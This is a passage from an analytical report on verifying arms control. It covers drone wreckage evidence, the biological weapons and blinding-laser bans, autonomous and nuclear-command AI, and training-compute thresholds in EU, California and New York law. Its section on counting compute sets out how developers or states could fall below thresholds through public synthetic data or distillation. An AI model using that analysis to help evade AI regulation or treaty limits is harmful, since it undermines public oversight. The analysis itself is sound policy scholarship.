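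Such a laboratory would also make it harder to stage evidence. A missing receiver is the strongest hardware clue and one of the easiest to fake, because a captor only has to remove one. Examiners could look for an empty connector or modem software with no modem to run, and they could compare drones recovered by different units over several months. Cheating by the drone's owner would be harder to detect. If a treaty counted a missing receiver as evidence of a violation, a state could install a cheap radio that nobody used. The V2U's missing modem is informative partly because Russia had no such treaty to evade.

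### What wreckage can establish

Wreckage has a large advantage over inspections and sealed records because the defender can examine a downed drone without the attacker's consent, whether or not a treaty allows it. The attacker therefore cannot refuse access by citing military secrecy. But the defender may have its own secrets to protect. If it publishes everything it has learned about the drone's navigation, the attacker may work out how the defender plans to jam it.

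Investigators can often establish where a weapon came from. Ukrainian intelligence named one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers of V2U components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*. After a Lancet fell in central Kyiv, Ukrainian intelligence published 3D models of the Lancet and a related munition and identified 62 foreign components, UNN reported in *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack*. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian uncrewed systems and found that American companies had made 57% of the processors.

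A manufacturer's name on a part does not show who sold it to Russia. When a Jetson Orin was found in another Russian drone, a version of the Shahed, Nvidia said it sold these modules to students, developers and startups and did not make them available in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Serial numbers and sales records may help investigators identify a distributor, which can help governments enforce export rules.

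Evidence of this kind can also be strong enough to identify a state that broke the rules. The UN Panel found that Turkey had violated the arms embargo on Libya by sending weapons, including the Kargu-2. It documented one arms delivery, by the cargo ship *Bana*, in detail. The ship's tracking signal disappeared on 27 January 2020 and returned two days later as the ship sailed away from Libya. The Panel obtained a receipt for fuel delivered in Tripoli, testimony from three crew members, and their photographs of a howitzer and an anti-aircraft gun on board. It had no comparable evidence of what the Kargu-2's software did.

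If a treaty banned certain autonomous weapons by their capabilities, wreckage could support a similar finding. A batch of drones with target-recognition software and no means of receiving commands would be good evidence that a state had fielded a banned type. The Geneva experts' capability test would suit this evidence. A treaty that prohibited only autonomous attacks would be much harder to enforce this way, because investigators would have to reconstruct a particular strike. Investigators also could not clear a state by finding only remotely operated drones, since an autonomous model might be rare or might not have been used yet.

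An alleged Ukrainian test shows how much outsiders can miss. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a claim by a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry that drones had been sent two years earlier to destroy anything in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, and says the test used ten quadcopters. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

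This claim is more direct than anything in the Libyan report, and it comes from the side that used the weapons. But a drone maker may gain from advertising what his products can do, and the reconnaissance drones arrived after the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed in August.

If the account is true, the first public report came about two years after the attack. Ukrainian intelligence published its findings on the V2U sooner, about four months after the drone's first known use in combat. In a long war, a four-month delay may leave time to develop countermeasures or put pressure on suppliers. But there would be no wreckage to examine before a surprise attack.

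## Two bans without inspectors: biological weapons and blinding lasers

Inspections, sealed records and wreckage all leave large gaps in verification, but states sometimes ban weapons anyway. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 nor the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has inspectors. The Soviet Union violated the convention on an enormous scale for well over a decade, while the laser protocol seems to have held. Any early agreement on autonomous weapons or nuclear AI would probably also rest on promises that nobody can fully check, so it matters why the two bans fared differently.

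### A ban based on purpose

Article I of the convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. It does not list forbidden microbes. A list would have gone out of date as biology advanced, and it would have banned legitimate work, since a vaccine maker may need the same bacteria as a weapons maker. The article allows a vaccine laboratory to keep a few grams of anthrax but prohibits a military depot from holding several tonnes.

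The drawback is that an outsider has to judge intent. A small quantity of anthrax in an army laboratory could be for testing gas masks or for the early stages of a weapons program, and the convention makes no organization responsible for finding out which. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States accepted this arrangement partly because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers concluded that they added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had long resisted on-site inspections, and the United States did not insist on them for weapons it no longer wanted.

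Soviet leaders evidently valued the weapons more. Soon after signing the convention, they expanded their program under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization. By most accounts, the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

An accident nearly exposed the Soviet program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Researchers could map the victims only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

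Foreign governments learned much more from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. British and American officials pressed Moscow in private and toured several sites in 1991, where their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits. That arrangement broke down within a few years, before Western teams had seen the main military laboratories.

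Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention entered into force. By Nitze's standard, detection this late was a complete failure, because the Soviet Union had ample time to develop and stockpile the weapons before anyone could respond.

### Why the protocol talks collapsed

A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a verification protocol. By 2001 the group had a draft that would have required states to declare relevant facilities, such as biodefense laboratories, accept occasional visits to them, and admit investigators if another state alleged a violation.

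The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheater but would expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. These complaints are the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, so answering both at once is difficult. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and that year's review conference adjourned without agreement.

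A ban based on purpose also put the United States in an awkward position. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called the project defensive because it helped them understand the threat, but a foreign inspector who found the bomblet might well have disagreed.

Daley attributes the failure of the talks partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. But he thinks the technology made these disputes harder to settle, because biological weapons work is hard to distinguish from civilian biotechnology and deeply integrated with it. This seems fair, since better detection equipment would have eased the disputes over biodefense and trade secrets, but not the one over export controls, in which some countries wanted easier access to biotechnology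 and others wanted to keep the right to refuse sales.

### The negotiations in late 2026

States returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group, which decides by consensus, to strengthen the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends another working group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures, including possible legally-binding measures." The draft would not create an inspectorate, but the new group would consider mandatory declarations, checks on and off site, investigations of alleged violations and possibly a dedicated organization. Under the draft, these measures should yield timely, credible evidence without harming national security or intellectual property. Negotiators failed to solve the same problem in 2001. The draft would also increase the convention's permanent staff from four to seven.

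By the secretariat's count, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text by the end of the August 2026 session. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that they had settled almost the whole list of topics for the new verification group, although the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding" earlier in the week. Russia and Iran had both raised objections in recent sessions. All agreement so far is provisional, so a state can still withdraw its consent to any paragraph if the whole report fails.

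NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as still deeply contested, a quarter of a century after they helped to defeat the protocol. The working group has five negotiating days left, in a final session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who was president of the 2022 review conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

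Even if the effort succeeds, inspections would still be far off. A review conference in 2027 would have to approve the new verification group. Under the 2025 draft, that group would report to the following review conference, unless states called a special conference sooner. CBW Events puts that following review conference in 2032, when the convention will be 60 years old.

CBW Events nevertheless credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. This claim is hard to test, because nobody knows how many states would have built them without the convention. But it is compatible with the Soviet violation, since a ban can discourage many governments with only a mild interest in the weapons even if it fails to stop a superpower determined to cheat.

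### The protocol on blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several countries were developing portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes at long range. Sweden and the Red Cross campaigned for a ban, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted one in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely.

The protocol prohibits states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with corrective lenses, and from transferring them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision in both eyes. States may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's optical equipment. Incidentally blinding someone with such a laser does not violate the protocol, but states must take feasible precautions to avoid it.

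Armies may also use dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's vision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) consider this exception central to the protocol's success. An army can use a dazzler to stop a driver or distract a gunner, so it gives up very little by renouncing lasers that permanently blind people.

The physical distinction between the two devices is less sharp than the legal one. Suppose a laser beam widens by 10 centimeters for every 100 meters it travels. Ignoring its initial width and any loss in the air, the beam is 10 centimeters across at 100 meters and one meter across at a kilometer. At a kilometer, the same light covers 100 times the area, so each eye receives about a hundredth as much. A device that only dazzles a sailor a kilometer away could therefore injure a sailor who is much closer. The protocol's ban depends on what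 the designers intended, so it does not need to set a limit on power or distance.

Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban on blinding lasers has worked "remarkably well to date." Nobody has publicly shown that a state has blinded enemy soldiers with a prohibited laser as a regular method of war, though there have been many incidents with weaker or unidentified lasers. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had given two American airmen minor eye injuries. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded members of a Philippine crew with a green laser. China denied wrongdoing both times. Neither case was a clear breach, because neither government reported permanent blindness.

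This record is encouraging, but the protocol is easier to comply with than the Biological Weapons Convention because it bans using and transferring the weapons, not developing or owning them. A state could stockpile blinding lasers and still comply, whereas the Soviet Union broke the convention merely by producing anthrax for weapons. Had the convention banned only the use of biological weapons, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already did, Biopreparat's laboratories would have been legal and the treaty's record would look much better.

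### Why the laser ban held better

Scharre and Lamberth use two criteria, desirability and feasibility, to explain why some arms control succeeds. Desirability depends on how useful and how horrible states think a weapon is. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or threatens political stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and verify that others do, and how many states have to take part.

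Verification is thus only one factor in whether a ban holds, and it need not involve inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth list several agreements without a formal verification system, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the Geneva Protocol. They argue that states need some way to observe whether a rival is complying, because restraint in war rests mainly on the fear that the enemy will respond in kind. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) support this with James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

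The table compares the two bans on the factors that seem most likely to explain the difference. The entries are rough judgments.

| Factor | Biological weapons | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low to Washington, high to Moscow | Low |
| Secrecy | Easy to hide in ordinary laboratories | Easy to hide, but possession is legal |
| Stigma | Very strong | Strong |
| Substitutes | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Dazzlers and ordinary weapons |
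| Evidence on victims | Disease that may look natural | Eye injuries that doctors can examine |

Stigma explains little of the difference. Scharre and Lamberth trace the revulsion against poison and disease to ancient prohibitions, and few governments have defended biological weapons in public. Soviet leaders publicly condemned these weapons while they built their program. The stigma did not stop them, though it may have made them hide the program more carefully.

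Military value explains more. An army with rifles, artillery and dazzlers has little need for a laser that blinds for life. Biological weapons could in theory kill over a very large area, and the Soviet Union thought this worth a huge secret investment even though it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal and decided that biological weapons were not worth the investment. So a substitute is not enough for a ban to hold, because each government decides for itself whether the substitute is adequate.

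Secrecy made it possible to act on this interest. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chance of detecting Soviet cheating was very low, so the expected loss that deterred it was small. Fear of reprisal could not deter it much either, because the United States could not respond to a program it did not know about. The laser protocol is less exposed to this problem because a state breaks it mainly on the battlefield, where the enemy can see the violation.

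Victims can provide some of the evidence of a violation. A blinded soldier survives, and a doctor can examine the damage to the retina, but it may be harder to work out which laser caused it and whether its designers intended that effect. At Sverdlovsk, a Soviet biological weapons program killed people on Soviet territory, and foreign scientists disagreed for years about whether the cause was a weapon or contaminated meat.

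The type of injury may also have made the laser ban more attractive. Sean Watts, whose work Scharre and Lamberth draw on, found that states have rarely managed to ban weapons whose wounds military hospitals can treat, but doctors can do very little for permanent blindness. Scharre and Lamberth admit, though, that it is not obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed.

Their criteria help organize the evidence but do not predict outcomes very precisely. States sometimes give up weapons that have military value, so renouncing a weapon does not show that it had little. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of chemical weapons, which most states have renounced even though the mere threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks that restrict vision and breathing and make shooting less accurate. The two bans also differ in too many ways to show how much any single factor mattered.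 The most defensible reading is that a ban can work without inspectors if states have little wish to cheat or would be seen cheating. In the biological case, one powerful state wanted to cheat and could do so unseen.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested whether governments demand the strongest verification for the most dangerous weapons. At a research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, they scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification provisions.

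The score depends on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access that inspectors get have the greatest weight, at 2.0 each. Two more have a weight of 1.5 each, namely whether an inspection happens automatically or the host can delay or refuse it, and how many phases of the weapon's life cycle the checks cover. The remaining two, which count for less, are whether the inspectors are independent of the parties and whether the treaty provides for national technical means.

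| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. More dangerous weapons therefore tend to get stronger checks, but there are large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored less than a third as much as START I, although biological weapons could kill huge numbers of people. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, scored above the average for high-risk weapons.

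Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. Washington and Moscow had similar forces and similar reasons to demand strict checks from each other, so their bilateral treaties have the highest scores. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. The biological case fits both this explanation and the physical one, since inspectors can count the missiles covered by most of the high-scoring treaties but not the microbes covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. The study does not separate the two explanations.

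It is also limited by having been done in two days. The team chose the weights, and the score measures what is in a treaty, not whether cheating would be found. The Antarctic Treaty's low score looks odd, since the treaty gives observers the right to enter any station at any time. A high score also doesn't guarantee success. The INF Treaty ranks third, but it collapsed after the United States accused Russia of violating it. The 13.97-point gap is best treated as rough evidence that danger alone does not produce verification. Someone also has to be able to design a workable check, and the states concerned have to be willing to accept it.

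### Autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can argue from these precedents that if states establish a clear norm first, it may restrain them even though nobody inspects their software. The blinding-laser protocol is one example, and the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions are others. Lamberth and Scharre note that the landmine and cluster munition bans require states to be open about destroying their stockpiles but do not require formal inspections. On this view, waiting for a perfect verification system would only give armed forces time to become dependent on the weapons.

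Even without inspectors, a norm can affect what governments buy, what companies sell and what officers are willing to order. The mine ban also suggests a way to handle exceptions such as ships' defensive guns. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions combine a simple promise never to use the weapon with complicated exceptions in the definitions. A treaty could likewise ban "autonomous weapons" outright and define the term narrowly enough to exclude those guns.

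The landmine precedent is weaker where military pressure is strong. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, decided to leave it because they wanted mines for their defense. They did so openly and lawfully, but their decision shows that the norm did not survive a large increase in the weapon's perceived value.

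Skeptics can argue that autonomy is already that valuable. A drone that finds its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can launch many of them without steering each. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing binding rules at Geneva. These countries are among those with the most to gain from the technology. If they eventually sign a ban, some may sign for the same reasons Moscow did in 1972 and keep a secret program in case a rival does too. A secret autonomous mode would also be much cheaper than Biopreparat, since it might need only new software.

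The comparison with biological weapons is imperfect because a state can use autonomous weapons against a single truck without risking an epidemic among its own people. This makes them more tempting to use than biological weapons, but it also means that a single violation would usually do far less damage. A few hidden drones would not be a significant violation by Nitze's standard, but a hidden ability to convert a whole fleet to autonomous operation would be.

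The laser precedent fits best if the rule is narrow. Dazzlers made it easy for states to give up blinding lasers. If states banned only autonomous weapons that search for and attack people, drones that guide themselves in the last seconds of flight might be a similar substitute. They would be only a partial one, because an operator still has to find each target and keep a link to the drone until the final approach.

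A more serious difference is that autonomous targeting is harder to recognize than the use of a blinding laser. A laser injury is a clue to the type of weapon that caused it, but a body hit by a drone's warhead looks the same whether a person or a program selected the target. An army may therefore suspect the enemy of using autonomous drones when it isn't, or face them without knowing it. Fear of reprisal is then a poor safeguard, since it works only if each side can tell when the other has broken the rule.

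Errors could do further damage. Lamberth and Scharre recount how German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler responded with the Blitz, and both sides abandoned their restraint over bombing cities. A drone authorized to attack only tanks might misidentify a group of people, and the other side could easily take the error for a deliberate violation.

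Governments could also borrow the laser protocol's focus on design. Scharre and Lamberth recommend that bans on new weapons refer to the weapon's intended purpose, because negotiators cannot foresee how technical details will change. The Geneva experts' capability test takes the opposite approach. A rule about purpose would probably stay relevant longer, but wreckage would be less useful for enforcing it, because evidence of purpose is more likely to be in secret state documents.

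### Nuclear command

States have more reason to want a ban on automated nuclear launch. Most governments see little benefit in automating launch, and the possible consequences are horrifying. Only nine states would have to agree, and the rule could be short and clear if it covered only the final decision to launch.

Like the existing pledges, it is weak because rivals could not check compliance. Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating the observable behavior of some military AI systems, such as how autonomous ships act near other vessels, but they note that this would not work for nuclear command. There would also be no victims to examine unless the system had already launched nuclear weapons.

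The Biological Weapons Convention is the more relevant precedent here because it shows how a government can misjudge a rival by assuming they both see a weapon the same way. Washington concluded in 1969 that biological weapons were not worth having and accepted a treaty without inspectors, but its own lack of interest did not show what Moscow would do. Governments could make the same mistake about launch automation, since American officials find the idea pointless but the Soviet Union still built Perimeter. A norm against automated launch is worth having for the governments it would restrain, but a government that relied on it for its own safety would need to ask which rival most fears losing its leaders in a first strike and what that rival might be building in secret.

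## Training-compute thresholds as a legal test

Rules about autonomy or purpose depend on what software will do or what its designers intended, whereas lawmakers regulating frontier AI have mostly started with the amount of compute used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set the threshold at 10^26.

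### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. (Parameters are mostly the model's weights.) The computer then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly:

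C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, FLOP. That is well above the European threshold and about a third of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a similar case. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens and reported a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the formula's result.

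Many newer models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the total compute would fall to about 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate the compute tenfold.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed it achieves. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at half that speed would need about 84 days to train the dense model. The two methods use different records, so an auditor with access to both sets could check one against the other.

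The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. The dense model's true total could therefore be between about 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, a range entirely above the European threshold. But if a developer honestly reports a figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the reported figure and the true total could be on opposite sides of the threshold.

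### Duties and powers

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as of 27 July 2026, with the threshold still at 10^25. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers are to estimate total training compute before the main training run, since they have to plan and allocate computing power in advance anyway.

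A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, or one below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact.

A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold need not stop training. According to the text of the act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

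The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts. Its *Article 92* page confirms that it can demand access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets it request the weights, the infrastructure hosting the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

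These powers are better suited to testing a model than to recalculating its training compute. An evaluator who has the weights can count the parameters but cannot tell from them how many tokens the developer used. A dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third as much as the same model trained on 15 trillion. The evaluator would need training logs or records of chip use, which the developer keeps, to tell the two apart. However, the act lets the Commission prescribe how developers measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation, with the aim of making them "comparable and verifiable."

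California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by changing the type of arithmetic. It also includes the compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

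New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, the developer determines whether its own model exceeds the threshold, and neither law explicitly gives an agency a power like the Commission's to demand the weights and test the model. The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25, would be exempt in both states.

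### Domestic rules, not arms control

All of these laws depend on a government's authority over companies that operate or sell in its territory. The Commission can fine a developer or shut it out of a large market, but neither the United States nor China can do the same to the other's military laboratories.

The laws were also not written to cover such laboratories. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A government that trained a huge model for its intelligence services and never sold it would not have to report it to the European Commission.

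A treaty could take at most the compute threshold and the counting rules from these laws. It would need another way to check whether developers reported their compute truthfully. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. It describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power confirm the notification before granting access, so a second party knows about the run. But this adds little when the developer owns its data centers, and a government could order a domestic cloud company to keep the run secret.

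### Compared with a definition of autonomy

Even so, a FLOP count avoids some of the problems that have slowed the Geneva talks. Engineers whose governments distrust each other should still arrive at roughly the same total if they have the same training records. But lawyers can disagree about whether an officer or a drone "selects" a tank, even with the drone's complete specifications, because they disagree about what the word means.

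The developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to decide how many chips to reserve and for how long, and those decisions largely determine the total. A weapon's designers, by contrast, may not know whether their drone is autonomous until they have settled the details of its software. A rival would not automatically learn what the developer knows, but the developer could declare its plan before training, which would help a limit meet Nitze's standard.

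A software update also cannot erase compute that a developer has already used. Further training can only add to the total, whereas a drone can switch from remote operation to autonomous attack and back within minutes. If an inspector established that a model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that figure could not be lower at the next visit.

Training compute tracks harm much less well. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities." Its examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess or predict the weather, which are not general-purpose despite the large amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say only that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk.

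Small models can also be dangerous. By a rough calculation, training from scratch even a large version of YOLOv5, the object-recognition program in Russia's V2U, takes 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of the European threshold. No limit on frontier training would affect the V2U, so a treaty limiting training compute could not substitute for rules on autonomous weapons.

Definitions of autonomy do not track harm perfectly either. They include a ship's defensive gun and exclude a drone that a remote operator aims at civilians. But critics of autonomous weapons object at least partly to autonomy itself, meaning a machine choosing whom to attack. Governments care about training compute only because they expect it to predict what a model can do, so a compute limit is useful only to the extent that this prediction is accurate.

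### What to include in the total

The advantage in clarity also depends on agreed rules for counting compute. The European Commission tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It excludes compute spent on safety tests, on failed experiments that only informed the researchers, and on auxiliary models that score outputs during training. It warns that the list of exclusions may change as the technology changes.

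Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Suppose training a model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private synthetic data for it takes another 4 × 10^24. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over the European threshold. If the developer published the data, it would have to count only 8 × 10^24, and the same model would fall below the threshold. A company might not want to give valuable data to its competitors, but a government might be willing to do so to stay under a treaty limit.

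Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher," creates a larger gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of private text, and a student with 20 billion parameters trains on all of them. Generating the text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP in all. Training the student takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, because the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Including it would bring the total to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

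Neither answer is obviously right, because the student has benefited from the teacher's training, but counting that training again for every student would make some small, weak models look like frontier models. The guidelines state that distillation and similar techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

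When the original developer trains a model further, such as by fine-tuning it, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. Another company that trains the model further normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model).

If the second company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the test for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 5 × 10^24 would take on the duties if it did not know the original figure, but not if it did. This is a reasonable way for a regulator to handle missing information, but in a treaty, a state's compliance could depend on what it claimed to know about someone else's model.

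These disputes are easier to settle than the ones over autonomy, because negotiators can write a rule for each case and calculate what it includes. Anyone could then apply the rule to the same records. But every counting rule changes which models fall under the limit, and governments with different strengths would press for different rules. For example, a state with few chips but access to another country's strong models would want distillation to count as little as possible.

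### Better algorithms and longer reasoning

Even a perfect count of training compute becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capability as developers learn to do more with each operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months.

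Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, the same capability will take about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. Halving every 14 months gives about 1.7 × 10^25, and halving every five months gives about 6.8 × 10^23. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 25.

These projections may exaggerate what a small developer could do. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements in 2025 and found that much of the measured progress came from methods that help far more at large scale, so progress for small models had been much slower than earlier estimates implied. If they are right, a rise in the average developer's efficiency would not necessarily let a state match a frontier model with a small secret run.

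Reasoning at inference also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A reasoning model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For the dense model, each generated token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, so a 500-token answer uses about 4 × 10^14 operations and 50,000 tokens of reasoning use 100 times as many. Training compute is the same in both cases. Daley argues that this kind of scaling can add "genuinely new capabilities" without a new training run.

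When the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles. With about 172 times as much inference compute, it scored 87.5%. A legal test based on training compute would not distinguish between the two results, because they came from the same trained model. A single benchmark does not show how much extra reasoning helps on other tasks.

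Training a model uses computing power once, but longer reasoning uses it for every question, so a government that wanted millions of long answers would still need a great many chips. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover inference or post-training, the additional training that follows the main run. Such a limit would be harder to define because much of the same computing power serves ordinary customers.

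Ranking models by training compute can mislead. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable in most respects than GPT-4.5, released that February, but Epoch found that it had probably taken less compute to train. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI got better results for its money by doing more post-training on a smaller model. A legal threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

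This may have been a temporary exception, since Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch had to say "probably" because OpenAI had not published its training-compute totals. Even specialists who follow the company closely could only estimate which side of a possible threshold each of two well-known models fell on.

### A line that has to move

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these limitations. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to select models for further scrutiny, and then rely on other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Daley thinks compute is also a defensible basis for agreements between states in the near term, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is complete. He does not consider it a permanent measure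 of capability.

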